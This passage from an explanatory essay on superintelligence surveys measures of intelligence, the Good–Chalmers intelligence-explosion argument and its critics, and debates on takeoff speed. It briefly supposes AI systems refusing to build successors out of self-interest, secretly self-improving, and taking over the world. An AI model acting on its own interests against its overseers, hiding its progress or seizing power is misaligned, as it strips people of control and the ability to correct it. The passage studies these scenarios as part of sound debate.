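The second obstacle, the lack of equal steps that Lewis also pointed out, would remain even if everyone agreed on the ranking. Ord's example is the Elo scale for chess. Underneath it is a simple model in which each player has a strength, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of strength, adjusted so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten. Here is a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and then improves (ignoring draws):

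| Elo lead over the opponent | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same games, but if each step takes five years, Elo points rise linearly, the odds rise exponentially and the chance of winning levels off. The ECI is similar, because its formula also turns differences in capability into odds.

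The choice of units affects any definition based on the size of a lead. Suppose the best human chess player is 1,200 Elo points above the median professional, and a superhuman player must lead the best human by twice that gap. In Elo points, the program needs a lead of 2,400, which means odds of a million to one in its favor against the best human. Skill can also be measured on a scale where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If the median professional has a strength of 1 on that scale, the best human has 1,000. The gap is then 999, so the program needs a strength of 2,998. That is only about 190 Elo points above the best human, or odds of about three to one.

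The AI Futures Project largely avoids this problem because it calculates standard deviations from a system's rank among people, and a player's rank is the same whether skill is measured in Elo points or in strength. But the method still needs an agreed ranking for each task, and it relies on an imaginary population for everything beyond the human range. It gives no meaningful position for an ability that no possible human would have, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals unaided.

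Ord also warns against treating a score that becomes infinite as infinite intelligence. METR's time horizon would become infinite if an AI completed tasks of the kind METR tests with perfect reliability, whatever their length. That AI might still be uncreative, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. He treats skill as "merely the output" of intelligence, because a developer can produce great skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. If two programs start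 with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by his measure.

This changes how we should judge several of the hard cases. Stockfish's strength is no evidence of intelligence. Our judgment of the theorem prover depends on how much training its results required and how far those results went beyond that training. Running a million copies of a researcher may shorten the time it takes to learn a new field, but it does not reduce the total experience needed.

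The choice of definition could also change when superintelligence is considered to have arrived. An AI that outperformed everyone at every existing job but needed a million examples to learn a new one could satisfy Bostrom's definition and fail Chollet's test. An AI that learned any subject from a single textbook would do well on Chollet's test before it had learned enough to outperform anybody.

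*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. Skill seems more important in most cases for predicting what AI will do to the world, since a company with enough compute can build a skilled system even if it learns inefficiently. Efficiency matters more where experience is scarce, as with pandemics and wars.

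In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues also put learning first. They propose that researchers aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do, and measure progress by how fast it adapts to new tasks.

### Whether there is a scale to exceed

A more basic objection is that intelligence has no single scale, so nothing can be at the top of it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that intelligence is meaningless "in and of itself". Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, seems brilliant only in comparison with other people, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him.

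Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would succeed in every possible environment. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

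They may be right about brains, but that wouldn't undermine the idea of superintelligence. Bostrom's definition covers domains of interest, not all possible problems, and it compares machines with people as they are. It also doesn't require a single scale. If an AI outperforms the best person at each of 100 kinds of work, it ranks higher however much weight we give to law or chemistry. Similarly, doctors have no single scale of health, but they can tell that an Olympic rower is healthier than a patient in intensive care.

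This reply is strong when the AI outperforms humans in every area, but weaker when the AI is behind in some, because people who care most about those areas can reasonably rank it below a human. It also shows only that the AI is ahead, so "greatly" still needs a unit of measurement or a practical test.

### How companies use the word

Companies often use "superintelligence" to name a goal, so having the word in a company's name does not necessarily mean it has built an ASI. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, reached a valuation of $30 billion in February 2025 without a product. Meta named a new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs the same year.

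Claims about finished systems need more care. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim often chooses the tasks. The paper also gives the best defense of such claims. If a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding further proof of generality can look like a philosophical objection to an obvious fact. That defense requires a wide range, so it wouldn't help a company that called a medical program superintelligent because it diagnosed illnesses better than any doctor. Like Stockfish, the program would be superhuman only in a narrow field.

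## The argument that AI could set off an intelligence explosion

The belief that ASI would soon follow human-level AI rests mostly on an argument that I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, published in a few sentences in 1965. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated it as explicit premises, which made it much easier to see what a critic has to deny.

### Good's reasoning

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes Good's core passage, which has four steps:

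1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Chalmers fills in some of Good's reasoning. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is among the machines people can design. As a better designer than any person, it could design a machine better than any of those, including itself. The new machine would be a better designer still and could repeat the step. Ord notes that Good left this repetition implicit.

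Good (1962) gave an earlier, more concrete and more cautious version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a human baby's potential would cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's potential would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. By "explosive" he meant that science would advance far faster than ever before. He thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but admitted that it might.

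### Why "unquestionably" does not follow

In a reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers reports a parody of the intelligence explosion argument, suggested by a teacher in the audience at one of his talks. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Because those activities include teaching teachers, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion".

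Hardly anyone would expect an explosion in teaching ability, although the argument for one follows the same steps as Good's. We may not be able to produce a superteacher at all. Even if we can, a teacher who is 10% better than a colleague may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain would probably make the gains shrink. If machines are different, it must be for a reason Good did not state.

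His premises show at most that each machine could design a better one. They don't establish how much better it would be, how long the work would take or whether the machine would do it.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI, in his sense, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, which makes it a demanding version of ASI. His argument is then:

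1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

The conclusion is that AI++ will arrive before too long. Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise and to the conclusion. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

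Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these periods to be conservative, and thought that years would also be reasonable for the later steps. With the longer periods, all three premises could be true without an intelligence explosion in the sense of years of progress happening within months.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose human designers have an ability of 100 and build an AI with an ability of 110. If the thesis is true, this AI can design systems 10% better than the best its makers could design, so it can build a successor at 121, which can build one at 133, and so on.

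Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, halving each time. The two cases start identically:

| Generation | Ability if every gain is 10% | Ability if gains halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

Ability passes 100 times the human level in the 49th generation if the gains stay constant, but it never reaches a score of 122 if each gain is half the previous one. Good's premises provide only that every machine designs a better one, which is true in both cases. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) uses the same kind of series to show that a system could improve itself infinitely many times without ever more than doubling its intelligence.

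The proportionality thesis repairs Good's argument by ruling out the halving case. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument requires every generation to improve by at least a fixed amount. The argument is then valid, but someone still has to show that machines could keep making improvements of that size. Chalmers said the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on this question, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

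An intelligence explosion also requires each generation of AI to be designed quickly. If each generation took twice as long to design as the last, starting from one year, ten generations of 10% gains would take 1,023 years and improve ability only 2.6-fold. Chalmers expects design times to shorten instead, because AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

### Reaching human level and going beyond it

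Chalmers's main argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, in that case, engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same processes.

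David Chalmers also argues that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom object that intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck. Anyone considering the question would still live on a planet where it had evolved, so our existence doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce. After reading their commentary, Chalmers gave the argument a secondary role.

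In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Machine learning has since produced systems that solve famous mathematical problems, although their abilities are still uneven. The first premise therefore depends much less on simulated brains than it did.

The second premise requires a method that developers can easily improve. Reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers remarks, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning looks much more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. The method only has to go slightly beyond the best human, so the premise does not conflict with McDermott's objection that no method can be extended without limit. A critic would have to claim that human intelligence lies at or very near the limit of what anyone can build, and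 there is little reason to think so.

### Whether the gains would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the idea that its intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

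Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are harder to catch. Drug research, for example, produced more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would not solve this problem, because it comes from the supply of ideas rather than from the people or machines looking for them.

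This is a good reason to expect a fixed amount of research to achieve less and less. But the amount would not be fixed if each generation of AI supplied more or better researchers. An explosion would then depend on whether research effort grew fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty. Equations that Ord discusses include that difficulty and still give runaway growth for some parameter values. Thorstad's pond analogy therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but it does mean that we can't simply assume the proportionality thesis.

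Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest did not speed up, the whole process would be only ten times faster. That would limit an explosion but not necessarily prevent one, because research at ten times the speed would do a decade's work in a year. Thorstad also points to physical limits, noting that transistors are already only about ten times the width of an atom. Chalmers accepts that there are limits but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them.

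Thorstad's evidence about performance is harder to interpret. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The survey measured performance in the two games by Elo rating, and a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The results for the games therefore support Thorstad only if Elo is the right scale for intelligence. The results for the other tasks do not depend on Elo.

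Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's own evidence is more damaging. Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He calls the difference in their design ability relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also isn't clear that the difference was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything. Thorstad is right that the example provides almost no evidence about the fortieth generation of self-improving AI.

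Part of the disagreement is about how fast growth must be to count as an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for what most writers mean by the term, though it would fit Chalmers's "within decades". *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, makes a similar distinction between strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. It defends the weak version, arguing that it is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety.

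### Whether a better brain is enough

Chollet made a different objection in his November 2017 essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. In his view, improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

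Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he founded. He wrote that chimpanzees also depend on their situation, and this did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than them. He argued that the range among humans is a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains are about the same size and design. He also cited the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which started without any record of human games and surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself.

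This is a strong reply to the claim that a mind must absorb human culture before it can exceed us. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a computer can play a complete game of Go quickly and determine the winner with certainty, while an experiment on a large AI model can be slow and its result hard to interpret.

Chollet also argued that civilization, not any individual brain, designs AI, so a single superhuman AI could not build its successor any more than one person could. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. People often combine their abilities badly, so a machine might not need the brainpower of a whole civilization to outperform one. He also guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but did less ambitious experiments, progress might speed up only 50-fold, which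 would still be enormous.

Chollet's best argument is that the resources going into science have grown exponentially while progress has been only linear. He said that physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. If AI research works the same way, better researchers might only keep progress steady. Yudkowsky broadly accepted the claim about recent science, but blamed bureaucracy and the need to teach every new person from scratch. Neither would necessarily hold back an AI, but he did not show that they were the main cause of the slow progress.

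The many mathematical results AI produced in 2026 are some evidence for his side because they show that slow progress in a mature field can speed up, although proofs are unusually easy to check.

### What the "self" in self-improvement is

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Salvaggio (2026) thinks this difference is central. To improve itself, a system needs a signal that distinguishes better from worse. Automatic checks provide one for coding and mathematics, but models trained with them have not necessarily become better at the other things that AI research requires. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) quotes an earlier, related worry from Walsh that being intelligent at a task is different from being able to improve your intelligence at it.

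Salvaggio therefore asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. Copies of the same model have the same training and tend to converge on the same approaches, so something has to supply variety.

He supports this with a study from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents designed and ran experiments and interpreted the results, and the people who wrote the papers graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the rest. When an approach had clearly failed, they kept going instead of starting again.

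These results count against the proportionality thesis for current models. An AI that is 10% better at coding will not be 10% better at designing AI if the hard part is choosing what to try. Salvaggio's image of a closed loop fits actual AI development less well, though, because developers run new experiments, collect data from users and employ people who notice when a project isn't making progress. The "self" that improves is the whole company, including its staff and chips. An explosion would require AI to take over the judgment that people now supply, or to manage without it by learning from experiments.

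### What the argument does not need

The argument does not depend on machines being conscious. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behavior, so an AI that designed a better AI would count as intelligent whether or not it had any experiences. Good made a similar point about motivation, noting that homing missiles act as if they were motivated.

Recursive self-improvement also doesn't require an AI to rewrite its own code. Ord includes building an entirely new system, which is how companies develop most new models today. Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

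An intelligence explosion does not require infinite growth. Chalmers thinks the laws of physics would eventually stop it, and the proportionality thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity.

The argument does not need a single measure of intelligence. Chalmers restates it for any ability that helps create systems with more of that ability, such as programming. If programming ability exploded, other abilities would also grow to the extent that they improve along with programming, or that better programmers can build systems that have them. He thinks this is more plausible for science than for happiness.

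Later machines might far surpass us through speed alone, without better algorithms. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an explosion in speed from one in intelligence, and Chalmers uses speed as a fallback argument. An AI that could do in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us, even if there were little room left to improve its algorithms.

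### Defeaters

Chalmers suspects that if an explosion fails to happen, the most likely reason is that someone chose not to cause it. People might decide that AI+ was too dangerous and ban it. An AI+ might refuse to build a successor because its designers built it to refuse, or because it saw the successor as a threat to its own interests. When Chalmers discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not prevent such research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop AI+ first.

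Disasters and shortages can be defeaters too, but the definition is harder to apply to them. If a shortage of chips stops an AI from building its successor, we could say that it had the ability but no chance to use it, or that it never had the ability. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry and says this matters little for his purposes. It matters more when someone uses the argument to make a forecast, because counting more bottlenecks as defeaters makes the conclusion easier to defend but less useful for predicting what will happen.

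Even if AI+ systems were generally reluctant to create more intelligent successors, a single one that strongly wanted to might be enough to overcome that reluctance. Chalmers thinks this could well be right if that system came first, but other AI+ systems might be able to stop it if it came later.

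## Fast and slow takeoff

The transition from roughly human-level AI to ASI could take hours or a century. People who call it "fast" or "slow" don't always say what they are timing, and the research group AI Impacts observes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are usually vague. Two people who expect the same events can therefore disagree about whether to call the takeoff fast or slow.

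### Rival ways to time a takeoff

Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when a machine reaches roughly human level to the arrival of strong superintelligence, which, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, means intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Some critics would rather measure takeoff by the work needed to align the systems, though that is harder to measure. They have a point, because thousands of AI agents helping with safety research could get more done in a month than ten people working alone.

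Cotton-Barratt and Ord also measure takeoff from near human level. They define its end as either when AI far exceeds humans in almost all areas or when AI does almost all productive work, and those two dates could be decades apart. They call a takeoff of a few months fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% growth a year, output doubles about every 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest worldwide growth in history.

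In 2023, Tom Davidson measured takeoff speed as the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He estimates how much more effective compute the second AI would need for its training, then divides by how fast developers are increasing it. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his answer as about three years. The 20% starting point is arbitrary, and the result depends on which tasks are counted. AI will probably be able to do 20% of the tasks in AI R&D before it can do 20% of those in the whole economy, so measuring from the AI R&D threshold would give an earlier start and a longer takeoff.

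In one hypothetical scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2028 and all of them in 2030. Research then gets harder, and strong superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2055. The law keeps AI out of most workplaces until 2040. When governments lift the restrictions that year, world output, which had been growing by 3% a year, doubles in twelve months.

| Measure | What it records | Result |
|---|---|---|
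| Bostrom's clock | 25 years from human level to strong superintelligence | Slow |
| Christiano's test | A one-year doubling with no earlier four-year doubling | Fast |
| Davidson's interval | Two years from 20% to 100% of tasks | Faster than he expected |

Bostrom's and Davidson's periods don't even overlap in this history. Davidson's ends in 2030, when Bostrom's begins.

### Speed, continuity and concentration

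A takeoff is continuous if AI passes through the intermediate levels of ability instead of jumping over them. Continuity is separate from speed. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden steps. AI could pass through every level between a competent researcher and a superintelligence in six weeks. It could also make one large jump and then hardly improve for thirty years.

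Concentration is about whether one project gets far ahead of the rest of the world in developing powerful AI or many projects advance together. Rapid progress doesn't necessarily put one project far ahead, because a whole industry can move quickly if its members copy one another.

Christiano's "slow" mostly means continuous, which confuses people. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than an abrupt one. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how quick a takeoff that passes his test can be. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. If human output grows by 3% a year, the economy might develop like this:

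| Year | Human output | AI output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 |

Total output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though AI's share of output rises from about 1% to about three-quarters in five years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would count as fast, because total output would grow by only about two-thirds in the four years before its first one-year doubling.

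### Effort and resistance

Bostrom explains the speed of a takeoff with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Neither has a unit, so their ratio helps organize the argument but cannot be used to calculate a date.

Bostrom expects the effort to improve AI to grow because human-level AI would attract investment. At a point he calls crossover, the system would start to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and each gain would then add to the effort behind the next.

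Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shows how much the speed of takeoff depends on recalcitrance. If a system starts with an intelligence of 100 and does all the work of improving itself, its effort equals its intelligence. With a constant recalcitrance of 10, it grows exponentially, gaining 10 points a month at first, 20 a month once it reaches 200, and 40 a month at 400. If recalcitrance instead rises in step with intelligence, to 20 and then 40, the system keeps gaining 10 points a month. Like Thorstad, Benthall thinks the easy improvements would come first.

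Bostrom did consider rising recalcitrance, contrary to what Benthall suggests. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, he expects diminishing returns from better diets and drugs for the brain, and eventually from simulated brains. He thinks recalcitrance could be low for AI around human level, because a single missing insight might complete an otherwise ready system. A new human-level AI might also improve quickly by reading the whole internet, or its owners might buy far more hardware.

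One reader of the guide objected that developers would already have used the text and the hardware to get AI to human level. That objection has held up well, because developers now use both from the start, so a future human-level AI is unlikely to find either unused. The missing insight remains possible, as it does for any technology.

The guide also questions whether crossover is close. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement would save them 0.05% of their time, which is far too little to drive the next improvement. AI models help their developers much more than that, but crossover requires the models to contribute more than all the people and other tools combined.

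More effort may also produce less progress than Bostrom assumes. The guide compares funding for renewable energy research, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of how the technologies improved, and finds surprisingly little connection. One example from another field can't establish whether the same is true of AI, where progress has depended heavily on spending.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

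In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly becoming more capable by improving itself.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to make better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and reveal itself only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe this. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without coming to dominate any industry. Hanson concluded that useful tools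 need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano on AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the way gears led to the steam engine, which led to the railroad.

Hanson still thinks change could be fast. He says the three great disruptions of the past, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each made the economy grow a hundred or more times faster, and that machine intelligence could do something similar. But the pioneers' advantage shrank over time. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking land and half through neighbors copying them. Edinburgh gained something from industrializing early, but it and the rest of Europe needed each other equally. Hanson expects the gains from the next disruption to be widely shared as well, so his disagreement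 with Yudkowsky is more about how concentrated the gains will be than about speed.

Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team combines published research with a few deep insights of its own and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI soon becomes more capable than everyone else put together. He expected the AI to keep its lead because AI projects in 2008 had such different designs that an improvement to one would be of little use to another.

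His main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are fairly similar to chimpanzee brains, and natural selection had time to add relatively few genes, but only humans build nuclear reactors and fly to the Moon. A modest change in design made humans far more capable in many fields, including ones no ancestor had encountered. If evolution produced such a change by accident, AI researchers might too.

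Hanson put more weight on culture. Language let people accumulate knowledge, and he thought a group with better brains, left alone in a forest without that knowledge, would still lose to modern society. The evidence partly fits both men's views. People had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they had engines, which suggests that accumulated knowledge matters a great deal. But chimpanzees have never accumulated anything comparable, so the brain had to change first.

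They also disagreed about what Yudkowsky was predicting. Hanson took him to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. Yudkowsky had written of weeks or hours, but said that two years would also be fast enough for his argument. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, so he saw no reason for the process to match a human idea of a short time. Hanson replied that if people noticed a two-year foom after one year, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

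### Christiano's case for continuity

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff was that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it usually comes first, and a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. Profit gives people a reason to build the weaker version first. If $10 billion would buy an AI able to take over the world, someone could probably have made money by spending $5 billion six months earlier on one able to transform it. Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were a major exception to this pattern.

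He considered human evolution the best argument against his view, but a weak one. Natural selection never favored chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so that ability could appear suddenly as a side effect of something else. But developers select AI for usefulness, so an AI at the chimpanzee's stage would be much more useful than a chimpanzee, and people would see the transformation coming.

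This is why Christiano said that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040. If the takeoff is abrupt, the world in 2038 might look much as it did in 2018. If it is gradual, the economy might have doubled between 2034 and 2038, and weaker AI would have transformed science, work and war before superintelligence arrived.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that this comparison holds the date of superintelligence fixed, whereas people who expected a gradual takeoff generally also expected superintelligence later. If an abrupt takeoff would produce superintelligence in 2035 and a gradual one would produce it in 2055, the gradual takeoff needn't have large effects any sooner. He is right about the comparison, though useful early systems could bring superintelligence forward by earning money for research and helping with the research itself.

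He also denied that having most of the ideas behind a technology gives you much of its impact. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A small improvement can also cross a threshold, as in a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, fewer than one in 20,000 remain after 10,000 generations, but at 1.001 their number grows about 22,000-fold.

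This example is a reply to Christiano's claim that AI that is mediocre at improving itself must come well before AI that is great at it. But the reaction is sudden partly because a neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each generation of AI took a three-month training run, 10,000 generations would take 2,500 years. Self-improving AI could surprise its developers in the same way only if it were far above the threshold or had much shorter generations.

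Yudkowsky's strongest reply is that regulations and habits delay the use of new technology, so weaker AI might have little effect on economic output before a much stronger AI appears. He expected growth to stay near its trend until AI abruptly ended the world. On that view, ordinary economic figures would not be evidence that a takeoff was far off.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect institutions to delay AI's effects, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI methods from product development and from adoption. A new model can be released suddenly, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to test it on its own patients, retrain staff, change procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes.

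Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology, so they do not use the word to mean unimportant. Factories that replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings and work to suit electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period. They think this gives people time to adapt, and that it is more useful to ask how much power an AI has than how intelligent it is.

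The theory accounts well for a sudden jump in ability. If a model became far better at diagnosing illness next month, hospitals would not suddenly make many more correct diagnoses. The theory is less reassuring about AI R&D, where the same company develops and uses the model, so AI could speed up its own development while hospitals and courts were still deciding whether to buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the outside world also slows research, because many abilities can be learned only through real use. Self-driving cars, for instance, needed many years of cautious testing on public roads.

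### What the record favors so far

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review from the GPT-4 era, scored the two men's predictions from their debate and put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right that AI would arrive before simulated brains, and that Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, would fail. Hanson was right about the importance of compute. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but actual progress has required vastly more compute.

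Hanson also predicted that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread from one project to another. Most leading models now use the same basic kind of network, the transformer, so a better method for one often helps the others. Readers of the review disputed part of this, pointing out that two language models cannot easily share what they have learned and that developers mostly train new systems from scratch.

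Later events have strengthened Hanson's case on concentration. Models from two rival companies shared the top of the ECI in November 2026. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario Hanson doubts, in which a team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big innovation and overtakes the world. One of the leading developers of 2026 could still pull away from the others, but unlike that team, it would have enormous resources and be watched by the rest of the world.

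Yudkowsky did better on a forecast about mathematics. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that both companies' systems reached that standard in 2025. Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about whether OpenAI's result strictly met the terms of the bet. Both men had thought such a result unlikely. Even if it counts, by Christiano's scoring rule it should only double the weight that people give Yudkowsky's judgment relative to his.

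The jump in the number of famous math problems solved in 2026 is better evidence that effects can be abrupt, although weaker systems had given mathematicians years of warning, as Christiano would expect. The much smaller effects outside mathematics fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

Christiano's economic test has no result yet, because world output has not doubled in either one year or four. But the test makes it harder to expect both a slow takeoff and superintelligence very soon. For output to double over the four years to the end of 2030, growth would have to jump to 19% a year almost immediately. If superintelligence arrived by then and soon caused output to double in a year, the takeoff would probably be fast by Christiano's definition, however smoothly the models had improved.

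Yudkowsky's view and the normal-technology view both predict ordinary growth for now, so observing it does not favor either one. They differ about what happens once AI can do nearly all of AI R&D, which it probably cannot do yet. Several years of gradual improvement are evidence against the idea that AI would go from useless to superhuman within weeks, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly an AI could improve after taking over the research.

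## The mathematics of runaway progress

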